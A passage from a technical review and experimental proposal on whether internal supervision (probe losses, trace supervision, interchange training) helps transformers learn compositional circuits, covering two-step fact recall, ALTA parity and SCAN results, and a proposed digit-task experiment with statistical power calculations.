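| a_i | 1 (first fact) | x (untrained) |
| b_i | 1 (identity example) | 1 (second fact) |

In the formula for the norm, the main term is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1-x|}$$

This equals about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are identical. Minimizing this term while fitting the training data therefore gives a_i a preference for c_i. Without the identity example, the lower left entry is also free, and the term has the same value whether both free entries are 0 or 1, so it no longer favours the right answer. Lin and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the optimal matrix answers every two-step question correctly if the training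 data includes the identity examples and incorrectly otherwise. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) similarly proves that such examples are necessary in its own simplified setting.

Identity training supervises only outputs, not hidden states, so it can't show what a probe loss would do. The simplified model answers unseen two-step questions correctly without ever computing b_i, because training has created a direct association between a_i and c_i, so it is also not a compositional circuit.

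The direct association also has limits. Lin and colleagues gave each subject C different linking entities, one for each possible first relation. Each subject then had C possible answers, and adding up rows gave the model no general way to select the right one for a particular subject and relation. As C increased, the accuracy of both the simplified model and a standard small transformer fell. Transformers that started with very small weights did better. Their hidden states for the subject and first relation also became more similar to those for the linking entity, so these transformers may have been using the linking entity.

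In pretrained language models, identity training did not significantly improve accuracy. Lin and colleagues think pretraining already has a similar effect, since ordinary text often repeats names. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models became more likely to give the right city even for prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". We would expect this if fine-tuning strengthened a direct link between the novel and the city.

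### Returning the linking entity to earlier layers

The lower layers of an ordinary transformer may have learned to look up a fact that the upper layers can't. A network that sends the linking entity back to its lower layers can use the same lookup for both steps. Zhang and colleagues did this with a looped transformer, whose top four layers share their weights with its bottom four. Its accuracy was 97 per cent when only the second fact had not been used in a two-step question before, and 84 per cent when neither fact had. On natural-language questions, the same design scored 79 and 66 per cent in these two cases. Yu and colleagues instead let lower layers read from higher ones at other positions in the text, which improved four pretrained models on five sets of questions.

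A looped transformer can fail to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary one on questions whose linking entity appeared in no two-step training example, and it answered almost none of them. They then built networks that pass the linking entity to the second loop as an input token. Two of three variants answered almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, these networks first improved and then got worse. They could still recall both facts, but the second step stopped working, so they lost the ability to combine them.

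*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) added explicit targets to this kind of feedback. The model reads a question in short chunks. After each chunk, a small extra module takes hidden states from near the top of the network and writes a short thought in words. For example, if a coin shows heads and Alice flips it, the thought is "tails". A second module compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. During training, the model learns to produce the correct thoughts, and later chunks receive these correct thoughts instead of the model's own.

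The next table compares percentage accuracy on two-step questions for Qwen2.5 1.5B. One set of questions requires facts from the fine-tuning data, and the other requires facts the model had learned before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Facts from fine-tuning | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Hidden thoughts without targets | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Written reasoning, removed step by step | 28.8 | 36.3 |
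| Supervised thoughts, fed back | 54.9 | 43.1 |
| Written reasoning | 54.8 | 43.1 |

Supervised thoughts performed as well as written reasoning on both sets. Hidden thoughts without targets barely helped, even though they also return information to the start of the network. This suggests that the targets matter as well as the feedback, although the two methods differ in other ways. Removing written reasoning one step at a time, which had taught a small transformer to multiply, was less effective here.

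Amos and colleagues also tested longer chains of steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on up to 10 coin flips was 98.4 per cent accurate on sequences of 10 to 100 flips. With written reasoning it reached 12.4 per cent, and with answers alone 54.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Longer sequences repeat familiar steps, so these results are better evidence that the model can reuse a rule than that it can combine values in new ways.

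This method's success does not directly imply that probe losses would work, because an ordinary probe loss leaves the supervised value in the hidden state, where later layers may not use it. Here, the model converts the value into words and returns it to the layers that process the rest of the question. Those layers also train on correct values, which gives them practice using this information. Other information can still reach the answer through the ordinary hidden states, so good accuracy does not prove that the model relies on its thoughts. A direct test would be to change "tails" to "heads" mid-sequence and check whether the final answer flips.

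## Tests in models whose circuit is known

When a language model answers a two-step question, researchers have to infer from its behaviour and from interventions whether it combined the two facts. In a known-circuit model, they already know which intermediate values the network computes, where, and how it combines them, so they can compare the effects of a training method with the known circuit.

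### Compiling, training and reverse-engineering a circuit

Researchers can be most certain of a circuit if they write the algorithm as a program and compile it into weights. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) does this for programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiled network follows the program by construction, but its weights are very unlike those that gradient descent produces. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero and that their features never overlap, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into the same neurons. A method that works on a Tracr network may therefore fail on a trained one.

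Gupta and colleagues built 86 networks that are more natural by training transformers to match known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the one GPT-2 Small uses for sentences such as the one about Mary and John.

They used interchange intervention training, but had to make it stricter, because the ordinary version only swaps components that the researcher has assigned to a variable. Suppose a network with three components should compute 3x + 2, and the researcher assigns the whole calculation to the first. If the second adds x to the output and the third subtracts it, they cancel out, and the network passes every swap of the first. But the output still depends on the other two, so the intended circuit doesn't fully describe the network. The strict version also swaps unassigned components and trains the network to keep its answer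 unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every swap of both kinds on validation data. In networks trained without the strict condition, some components outside the intended circuit still had large effects on the output. The strict networks also had weight distributions much closer to those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are. However, this training gives a weaker guarantee than a compiler does, because unassigned components could still affect the output on inputs from outside the task.

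Researchers can also train a small network in the ordinary way and work out its circuit afterwards. Its weights are natural, but the circuit is a hypothesis, and confidence in it depends on the interventions that support it.

### How a program supplies internal targets

ALTA is the compiler most relevant to internal supervision, because its programs also provide the correct value of every intermediate state. An ALTA program consists of named variables, attention heads that copy variables between positions, and rules that update the variables at each position (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024). The compiled transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so programs can contain loops.

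One of their programs computes the parity of a sequence of bits. Each position starts with its own bit as its running parity, and the first position starts out marked as finished. In every layer, each position reads the parity and the mark of its left neighbour. If the neighbour is finished and the position isn't, the position flips its parity when the neighbour's is 1 and, in either case, marks itself as finished. For the input 1, 0, 1, the variables change as follows:

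| | Running parity | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | yes, no, no |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | yes, yes, yes |

The last parity is 0, so the number of ones is even. An execution trace records all the variables at every step.

The compiler turns each rule into one unit of the feed-forward block. For example, one rule sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is unfinished, its neighbour is finished, the neighbour's parity is 1 and its own is 0. The unit adds four inputs, one for each condition, and subtracts 3, so it is active only when all four hold. The pair units in the memorising solution to the digit task work the same way, with two conditions instead of four.

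In trace supervision, the researchers run the program on every training input and collect the variables before and after each feed-forward step. If z_n is the vector of variables before a step and z′_n the vector after it, they train the feed-forward block F to minimise

$$L_{\text{trace}} = \sum_n \lVert F(z_n) - z'_n \rVert^2$$

They compile all the other weights, including those for attention.

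A trace specifies far more of the computation than an ordinary probe loss. It sets a target for every variable at every position and layer, and fixes how the network encodes each value. The compiled attention heads deliver the values to the right places, and during training the block receives correct inputs with only a little added noise. Most importantly, the result of every combining step has its own target. In the digit task, a trace would include the adder's output as well as f(a) and g(b).

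Shaw and colleagues also suggest a method closer to a probe loss. It would only require that a linear classifier can predict the variables from the hidden states, and would not need compiled weights. They leave this to future work.

### Parity with and without a trace

The researchers trained networks on sequences of up to 20 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 40. They took traces from three programs. The first is the program above, in which each position finds its neighbour by relative position ("one to the left"). The second does the same using absolute position numbers. The third counts all the ones in a single attention step, then looks up whether the count is odd or even. The table gives percentage accuracy, and guessing would score about 50.

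| Training | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (eight designs) | 100 | 49–65 | 48–52 |
| Trace, relative positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trace, absolute positions | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Trace, counting | 100 | 78 | 50 |

The eight designs trained only on answers had 8 or 40 layers, with and without shared weights. Some could handle longer sequences, but only those with no more ones than the training sequences had. Beyond that number of ones, they gave the same answer to every sequence. They behaved much like the counting program, although it needs 31 rules to cover the training data and the program with relative positions needs only seven. Shaw and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, training favours algorithms that need few layers over algorithms that need few rules.

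With a trace from the program with relative positions, the network solved every test sequence. This is good evidence that a network can learn a combining step if the result of that step is also a target, but weaker evidence of composition in the trained weights. The feed-forward block works with only four yes-or-no variables, so a lookup table with 16 entries would be enough, and short sequences already contain every combination the program needs. The network can handle longer sequences because the compiled attention heads and the repeated layer apply the same table again and again.

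### Gaps that a full trace leaves open

The other two traces also gave correct targets for every variable, but the networks trained on them failed on longer sequences because the training sequences never used some parts of the program. No sequence of 20 bits has a thirtieth position or contains 25 ones, so the traces do not determine how the network should respond to either. Lack of capacity does not explain the failure, because these networks' feed-forward blocks had four hidden layers of 4,096 units, while the successful network had two layers of 128.

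Shaw and colleagues developed a way to predict such failures without training a network. They call a program's rules minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change a result somewhere in the training data. They analyse a loss similar to the one above, with a small added penalty on the size of the weights. If the rules are minimal, the compiled weights of the feed-forward block are a local optimum, in the sense that a small change to any single weight increases the loss. If some rule never applies in training, the trace loss doesn't depend on the outgoing weights of its unit, so only the penalty affects them, and it pushes them towards zero.

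The researchers predict how a trained network will generalise by deleting the unused parts of a program and testing what remains. For all three parity programs, the reduced versions succeeded and failed on the same kinds of sequence as the networks trained on traces. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimum, but the agreement suggests that the analysis identifies the main obstacle here.

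By the same analysis, whether the minimal version solves the held-out pairs in the digit task depends on the algorithm. A program that adds f(a) and g(b) in one step needs a separate rule for almost every pair of values. The rules for the 20 held-out pairs never apply in training, so the minimal version lacks them and fails on most of these pairs. Another program could repeatedly add 1 to the first value (with 0 following 9) and subtract 1 from the second until the second reaches 0. For (3, 5), it would start from 7 and 6 and count 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3. This takes only about twenty rules, and the training pairs use all of them, so the minimal version still solves every held-out pair. Both programs start from f(a) and g(b), so supervising only these two values can't determine which algorithm a network learns.

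### SCAN with up to 512 layers

ALTA can also express a solution to SCAN, the command-translation task that Jiang and Bansal used. The program builds a tree of the command's structure, then moves through the tree to write out the actions. The program and the compiled network both solve every example in the dataset. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the feed-forward block needs fewer than 2,000 units because each rule depends on only a few variables.

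Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on four difficult splits of the data. One tests longer action sequences, and the other three test new combinations of familiar parts. When trained only on commands and actions, no network got more than 13 per cent of the test examples right on any split. The program needs up to 512 layers, so they tried networks with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, but the extra depth did not help. Even two-layer networks fitted the training data, which suggests that the networks again learned a shallow algorithm that does not generalise.

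The minimal version of the SCAN program solves all four test sets, so the training data contains enough examples to determine every rule the program needs. This makes trace supervision promising for SCAN, but Shaw and colleagues report trace-supervised training only for parity. A network may also not need a full trace, since Jiang and Bansal's small transformer needed only two counters for the length split.

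### Whether training finds or keeps a compiled solution

A network trained only on answers might fail to learn the sequential parity algorithm because its loss doesn't favour that algorithm, or because gradient descent can't reach it. To separate these explanations, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, added the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the loss. This favours networks whose weights take only a few distinct values, as compiled weights do. They used a 42-layer transformer, and again trained on inputs of up to 20 bits and tested on inputs of 21 to 40.

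| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the weights (bits) | Accuracy on longer sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 56.4 |
| Random | Loss plus description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4 |
| Compiled | Loss plus description length | 870 | 100 |

All three networks solved the training sequences. The new objective strongly favours the compiled solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find it. The same thing happened on a much simpler task, in which a two-layer network had to copy four bits. The best total from random weights was 337 bits, compared with 99 for weights the researchers set by hand. The obstacle in these experiments was therefore optimisation, since the network could represent the solution and the objective favoured it.

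These results are less informative about whether training would preserve a compiled solution. Shaw and colleagues used the compiled weights mainly to find how low the objective could go, which does not test how stable the weights are under long training. They also cite Abudy and others, who started recurrent networks from perfect weights for algorithmic tasks. Standard penalties on large weights pushed the networks away from that solution, while a penalty based on description length did not. A developer who installs a circuit could therefore lose it during ordinary training.

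Neither objective in this comparison includes intermediate values. The earlier experiments with traces produced a general parity solution from a randomly initialised feed-forward block, but the compiler had already supplied the attention weights, so gradient descent had much less to learn.

### A circuit for rules that change with every puzzle

Ordinary training can produce a compositional circuit without any internal targets. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced one in a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. They trained it on 10,000 puzzles whose symbols changed meaning from one puzzle to the next. A puzzle might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, show that "A S D" gives "pink red", and ask for "B S A". The network has to infer that S swaps its two neighbours and answer "red blue".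 It solved 98 per cent of 2,000 test puzzles, all with new combinations of definitions.

The circuit computes two kinds of position and matches them. Attention heads in the encoder first label each colour in the definitions with the position of its symbol in the question. In "B S A", for example, "red" is labelled "third" because it is the colour for A, and "blue" is labelled "first" because it is the colour for B. Other heads compute which symbol position each colour in the worked example's answer came from. In "A S D", the answer's first colour, pink, came from the third symbol. To produce its own first colour, the decoder reads "third" from the example and selects the colour with that label in the definitions, which is red. It then does the same for the next colour. The matching rule doesn't depend on the particular colours or symbols, so it works for new puzzles.

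Tang and colleagues tested this account by disabling particular heads, and the position labels disappeared from later parts of the circuit, as expected. They also swapped the position information for A and B at an early head while holding the signal from the worked example fixed. The final head then shifted its attention from red to blue, again as expected.

The swap is good evidence that the final head uses the position labels, but an incomplete test of the circuit, because it changed where that head attended without fully redirecting the colours in the answer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that do similar work. A reference circuit would have to include these heads. Another network could also solve the puzzles with a different circuit, so a mismatch with this one would not prove that the network fails to compose.

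### Holding part of an induction circuit fixed

Analyzing a finished network doesn't show which parts were hard to learn. Researchers have studied this in the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. After "A B C A B", for example, it predicts C. As Barez and colleagues explain, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. When the network reaches the second B, an induction head in a later layer uses this record to find C and copies it to the output.

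Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers on a similar task. Each sequence contained two images with randomly chosen labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them, and the network had to label the third image. For a while, it guessed between the two labels, so it was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent. The researchers had left a fifth of the possible pairs of labels out of training, and the network also succeeded on those.

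To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed some of the network's activations at chosen values throughout training and let the rest of the network learn. Unlike a probe loss, clamping can supply a value from the start, so researchers can see how the other parts develop when one part is already in place.

The study found that three parts of the circuit each develop smoothly, and that their interaction could produce the sudden rise. Earlier research had concentrated on matching, the step that finds the right position. But one of the three parts copies the label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy, so matching alone can't explain the delay. A probe loss that made the previous token readable at each position would help only with matching, and the network would still have to learn to copy.

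In another experiment, the researchers switched off all but one of the eight heads in the second layer throughout training. The network learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly than with all eight. After normal training, the strongest head was about 98 per cent accurate on its own, yet removing it from the full network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The extra heads seem to speed up learning and then serve as backups.

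### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained one network with a probe loss on the features alone and others with different methods, then compared each with a known circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual training. Tang and colleagues trained their networks on answers, with no losses on hidden states, as did Singh and colleagues.

The parity experiments with ALTA come closest to a direct test, because they vary the internal supervision while the correct algorithm is known. But they only compare networks with no internal targets to networks with a target for every variable in every layer. No network has targets for the values it must combine but none for the step that combines them.

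## Experiments that would settle the question

The experiment proposed here would make the missing comparison with a known circuit. Its predictions are based on argument instead of data. It uses the digit task and a three-step version of that task, with a compiled model of each as a reference. The networks are small enough for one research group to train several hundred of them.

### Four rival hypotheses

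The most optimistic hypothesis, the sufficiency hypothesis, is that once a hidden state encodes f(a) and g(b), training on answers is enough to produce the part of the network that adds them.

Under the upstream-only hypothesis, a probe loss helps the network compute the supervised value but doesn't help with later computations that use it. Supervising the sum should therefore help the network learn the adder, which produces the sum, but supervising the operands should not, because the adder comes after them.

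The more pessimistic unused-copy hypothesis is that the probe loss adds a readable copy of each value, but the network still produces its answers without using that copy, like the memorising network with zero loss.

If the label-information hypothesis is right, any gain comes from the extra labels, so a network that learned the same facts from ordinary examples, with no target for its hidden state, should improve just as much.

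### Choosing the held-out pairs

In the digit task, each digit has to appear equally often in the held-out pairs, but this is not enough. Suppose a network represents 7 the same way whether it comes from f or from g, and adds the two representations. The sum is the same in either order, so the network could look up the answer for a pair of values without regard to their order. For example, the pair (3, 5) has the values 7 and 6, and (9, 7) has the values 6 and 7. A network that had memorised the answer to (9, 7) would get (3, 5) right without any rule for adding the values.

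A related shortcut has already distorted published results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions such as sorting and filtering. Networks trained only on final outputs appeared to handle new sequences, but mostly when a new sequence had the same effect as one from training. Accuracy fell to nearly zero without this overlap, and it also fell as the positions of the functions differed more between training and test.

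The following split avoids both problems. The experimenter holds out 20 value pairs: (3, 3), (8, 8), and both orders of 0 and 8, 0 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 6, 6 and 1, 1 and 9, 9 and 2, and 2 and 3. Among these pairs, each value occurs twice in each position, and each of the ten answers is correct for two pairs. The mirror image of a held-out pair is never in the training set. Adding the same constant to every value, modulo 10, gives nine more splits with these properties, which can be used for pilot runs.

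The correct answer to a held-out pair also never occurs in training with either of the pair's digits. For example, the answer to (3, 5) is 3, and no other pair with a = 3 or b = 5 has that answer. A network that learns only which answers tend to go with which digits would therefore score below chance.

Pilot runs are needed because a network trained only on answers may learn modular addition. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) found a critical training-set size for a toy addition task, and *Exploring Grokking* (2024) found that success at addition modulo 97 depended on the share of pairs used for training, which ranged from 15 to 90 per cent. If most output-only networks solve the 20 held-out pairs, the other methods can improve on them only slightly. The experimenter should then hold out more pairs per digit until output-only training usually fails.

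### The network, the longer task and the references

Each digit enters the network as a one-hot code. Two layers produce a hidden state of 96 numbers, and two more compute the answer from it. The first 16 numbers of the state form a block for f(a), and the next 16 form a block for g(b). The other 64 have no target, so the network can use them to bypass the blocks. Every input also contains two distractor digits, d and e, which don't affect the answer.

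The three-step version adds a digit c and uses the same tables twice:

$$s = (f(a) + g(b)) \bmod 10, \qquad y = (f(s) + g(c)) \bmod 10$$

For a = 3, b = 5 and c = 1, the intermediate value s is 3, f(3) is 7 and g(1) is 8, so the answer y is 5. This version matters because a linear probe can read f(a) from the raw input but not s. Supervising s therefore trains the upstream layers to do a nonlinear computation. If the experimenter holds out the same 20 value pairs at both additions, the 1,000 possible inputs fall into four groups.

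| First addition | Second addition | Inputs | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 640 | These are the training inputs |
| New | Familiar | 160 | The right s for a new pair |
| Familiar | New | 160 | A rule that combines s and c |
| New | New | 40 | Both |

In the three-step version, the network needs enough layers after s to look up f(s) and add it to g(c).

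The compiled model for the digit task has a state of 20 numbers, ten for f(a) and ten for g(b), and one rule for each of the 100 value pairs. These rules are also a lookup table, but a complete one, so the model's downstream half gives the right answer for any pair of values. Shaw and colleagues' compiler produces models that apply one layer repeatedly, so its model for the three-step version of the task can use the same rules for both additions.

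It would also be useful to train a reference network whose connections follow the structure of the target computation. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, compared such networks with ordinary networks of the same size. In the digit task, the reference network's first block would read only a and its second only b. If this network also fails on the held-out pairs, separating the operands is not enough for these downstream layers to learn the rule from 80 pairs.

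### Training arms

The digit task has nine training arms. All of them use the 80 answers, the same network and the same number of training steps.

| Arm | Additional training |
|---|---|
| Task loss only | None |
| Operands, separate readouts | Two probes predict f(a) and g(b), each from its own block |
| Operands, shared readout | One probe predicts both values, each from its own block |
| Sum | A probe predicts f(a) + g(b), from 0 to 18, from both blocks together |
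| Distractors | One probe predicts a table value of d from one block and of e from the other |
| Swaps within positions | Counterfactual training replaces a block with the same block from another run |
| Swaps between positions | As above, but a block can also replace the one for the other operand |
| Single-digit examples | The network receives one digit and a blank, and outputs a letter for its value |
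| Sum as a second output | The network outputs f(a) + g(b) alongside its answer |

The distractor arm controls for the possibility that any extra target improves training. Its tables have ten entries each, like f and g, so they are just as hard to learn.

Separate and shared readouts use the same labels but provide different information. With separate readouts, the label 7 for a = 3 is arbitrary. If the experimenter permuted all the labels for a, the probe could permute its outputs and the network's problem would stay the same. A shared readout must give the same label to a = 3 and b = 7, because f(3) and g(7) are both 7. The shared label indicates that the two digits contribute the same amount to the sum, a comparison the pointer task lacked.

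The single-digit examples give the network the information in the shared labels without an internal target. The network has to output the letter H when a = 3 and b is blank, and also when b = 7 and a is blank. Letters are better than digits because they don't reveal how the operands relate to the answers. The arm with the sum as a second output is the corresponding control for the probe loss on the sum.

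The two swap arms must not reveal the held-out answers either, so the experimenter leaves out the 1,280 swaps of the f(a) block that lead to a held-out value pair and trains on the other 5,120. The same numbers apply to swaps of the g(b) block and to each direction of swapping between positions. Swaps between positions also reveal which values of f and g are the same, as the shared readout does.

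The three-step version needs only five training conditions: the task loss alone, a probe loss on s, a probe loss on an equally hard sum of two distractor values, training with swaps of s, and training with s as a second output. Only the 640 training inputs should have labels for s, because labels for new pairs would give the network the result of the first addition.

The experiment could also include other methods. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) measures how consistently a network's hidden states follow the rules by which words combine, and trains networks to reduce the inconsistency. This training targets the combining step without specifying any intermediate value, so it would complement the probe losses. However, each added method requires another statistical comparison.

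### What to measure

Answer accuracy is the share of the 20 held-out pairs that a network gets right. A network counts as successful if it solves at least 18, which random guessing would almost never achieve.

The experimenter measures probe accuracy by training a new linear probe for each network on the training pairs and testing it on the held-out pairs. Each network needs a new probe because some arms don't use one during training. If the new probe succeeds on the training pairs but fails on the held-out pairs, the values themselves have not generalised.

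Researchers should measure interchange accuracy on the 1,280 swaps that lead to held-out pairs. Each of these swaps changes the correct answer, so a network that ignores the replaced block scores zero. They should score the other 5,120 swaps separately, to test whether the network uses the value in familiar combinations. A network that ignores the block still scores 12.5 per cent on those swaps, because some of them replace a value with itself.

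The experimenter should replace the whole block instead of searching for the best coordinates to swap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that the usual objective for learned swaps can keep rewarding larger effects even beyond the effect of replacing the whole state. In arms without designated blocks, the experimenter can subtract the average state for the old value and add the average state for the new one.

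The effect of deletion is the drop in accuracy after removing a value from the state. If P projects onto the directions that distinguish the ten values of f(a), the altered state is

$$h' = h - Ph$$

There are at most nine such directions, since the differences between ten averages and their common mean span at most nine dimensions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares this kind of deletion with removing the same number of random directions, which is the right baseline here too. If the network already fails on held-out pairs, deletion can't lower its accuracy on them much, so the experimenter should also measure the effect on training pairs. As with other erasure tests, a drop in accuracy would not prove that the network computes f(a). If accuracy drops no more than it does with random directions, the value may be an unused copy.

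The last measure is whether one part of the network does the same job in different contexts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze trained networks and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform a given task. They had trained one feedforward network to compute both a + b and c + d. After they removed the weights it needed for a + b, it still got 94 per cent of the c + d sums right, because it had learned addition separately for each pair.

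In the digit task, the experimenter can search the downstream weights for a subset that solves the 40 training pairs in which *a* is from 0 to 4, then test whether it also solves the ten held-out pairs in which *a* is from 5 to 9. A general adder should solve them, but a table with one entry per value pair should not. Even the compiled model would fail, because it has one rule per pair, so failure doesn't prove that a network can't combine values correctly. Csordás and colleagues also stress that a network can compose functions without reusing weights.

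A layered network can't reuse weights between the two additions of the three-step version, because the additions happen in different layers. Testing for reuse requires a second architecture that applies the same layers repeatedly. The experimenter should analyse its results separately, since a probe loss on s in that architecture would also train weights that perform the second addition.

### The transplant test

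If a network fails on held-out pairs, the missing part could be upstream or downstream of the supervised state. A transplant test can locate it by connecting half of the trained network to half of the compiled model. Write h(x) for the trained network's state on input x, r(x) for the compiled model's state, and D and D_r for their downstream halves. The two states use different codes, so the experimenter first fits a linear map in each direction, with a constant term:

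$$A, c = \arg\min \sum_{x} \lVert A\,h(x) + c - r(x)\rVert^2, \qquad B, k = \arg\min \sum_{x} \lVert B\,r(x) + k - h(x)\rVert^2$$

Both sums cover only the training pairs. The experimenter then computes D_r(A h(x) + c) and D(B r(x) + k) on all pairs, without the retraining that Baan and colleagues used.

The map A should take only the two supervised blocks (32 numbers) as input, because with all 96 numbers of the state and only 80 pairs, it could fit almost anything. Arms without blocks can use the 32 directions in which the state varies most with a and b. The map B has at most 19 free parameters for each entry of h, so 80 pairs are enough to determine it.

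The maps should be fitted to the states rather than to the answers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared both methods by connecting layers of image classifiers. As a basic check, they tested whether each layer was rated most similar to itself. Maps fitted to the states always passed, while maps fitted to the answers passed in 64 per cent of cases for one architecture and 24 per cent for another. They found that maps fitted to the answers tended to produce states that would never normally occur in the receiving network but still led to good answers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had suspected the same problem when they connected distant layers and still got high accuracy.

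Transplants both ways are necessary because, as *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out, a map can use directions in the source network that don't affect that network's behaviour. The compiled adder could work perfectly with values that the trained network doesn't use. The reverse transplant, from the adder into the trained network, tests the trained downstream half with values known to be correct.

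| Trained upstream half, compiled adder: held-out pairs | Compiled upstream half, trained downstream half: training pairs | The same: held-out pairs | Missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Neither half on its own |
| Right | Right | Wrong | A general rule for combining the values |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | A downstream half that relies on the values |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct values for new pairs |
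| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct values and a general rule |

If both transplants succeed but the complete network fails, its state on new pairs probably contains something that disrupts the downstream half. The linear map B would have filtered this out.

The memorising network with 80 pair units is a useful control because its fault is known. Its twenty value units would work with the compiled adder on all 100 pairs. In the other direction, its downstream half should fail even on training pairs, because a linear map can't turn two separate values into 80 pair units. If the test doesn't give these results, the experimenter shouldn't trust it on trained networks.

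For the arm that supervises the sum, the experimenter should cut the compiled model after its adder. In the three-step version, the cut comes after s.

### Predictions and refutations

The next table gives the success rate each hypothesis predicts on held-out combinations. "Low" means no better than training with the task loss alone, and a dash means the hypothesis makes no clear prediction.

| Arm | Sufficiency | Upstream-only | Unused-copy | Label-information |
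|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Operands, separate readouts | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Operands, shared readout | High | Low | Low | High |
| Sum | High | High | Low | Same as second output |
| Distractors | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Swaps within positions | High | High | High | Low |
| Swaps between positions | High | High | High | High |
| Single-digit examples | – | – | – | High |
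| Sum as a second output | – | – | – | Same as probe loss |
| Probe loss on s, first addition new | High | High | Low | Same as second output |
| Probe loss on s, second addition new | High | Low | Low | Same as second output |

The predictions for the swap arms assume that a network generalises once it has to use the values, which the permitted swaps don't guarantee.

The experiment would refute the sufficiency hypothesis for this network and task only if the values are readable on the held-out pairs but the answers are still wrong. In that case, the transplant should show that the upstream half works but the downstream half has not learned a general rule. If the values aren't readable on the held-out pairs, the hypothesis remains untested, as with the linking entities in Llama 3.

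The upstream-only hypothesis is wrong if supervising the operands clearly improves on both the task loss alone and the distractors. It is also wrong if the supervised sum is correct on training pairs but wrong on held-out ones, since the probe loss would then have failed to build even the upstream part. The three-step version is a sharper test. If the hypothesis is right, supervising s should help when the first addition is new but not when only the second is.

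The unused-copy and upstream-only hypotheses make the same predictions for the operand arms, so answer accuracy can't separate them, but swaps that lead to training pairs can. The unused-copy hypothesis is wrong, and the network is using the supervised values, if the answers follow the swapped-in value, deleting the supervised values does more damage than removing random directions, and the trained downstream half works with compiled values. Retraining the operand arms without the 64 spare numbers would show whether the result depends on having room for a bypass.

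Separate readouts could refute the label-information hypothesis, because their labels contain nothing new. If networks trained with them do better than networks trained on the task loss alone, the benefit must come from how the probe loss shapes the state. The hypothesis would also fail if networks trained with the shared readout did clearly better than those trained with the single-digit examples. Equal results in that second comparison would be weaker evidence in its favour, since ordinary examples might also make the values readable, which the new probes would test.

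If the distractor arm showed a large gain, none of the four hypotheses could explain it. The extra loss would be helping for a reason unrelated to the intermediate values, for example by discouraging memorisation.

### How many networks to train

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different solutions. In one setting of *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), only one of three runs showed clear grokking. The experiment therefore needs many random seeds per arm. The sample size is the number of networks, so 20 networks that each answer 20 held-out pairs give 20 independent results, not 400.

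Suppose that none of 20 networks in an arm succeeds. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The true success rate is therefore below about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This would rule out the claim that the method usually works, but not that it works one time in ten. With three seeds and no successes, the limit would be 63 per cent. To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the experimenter would need 59 failures in a row.

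An arm needs more than a few successes to differ significantly from the task loss alone. If none of 20 networks succeeds with the task loss alone and five of 20 succeed in another arm, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single comparison. With eight arms to compare with the task loss, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00625, and an arm then needs eight successes.

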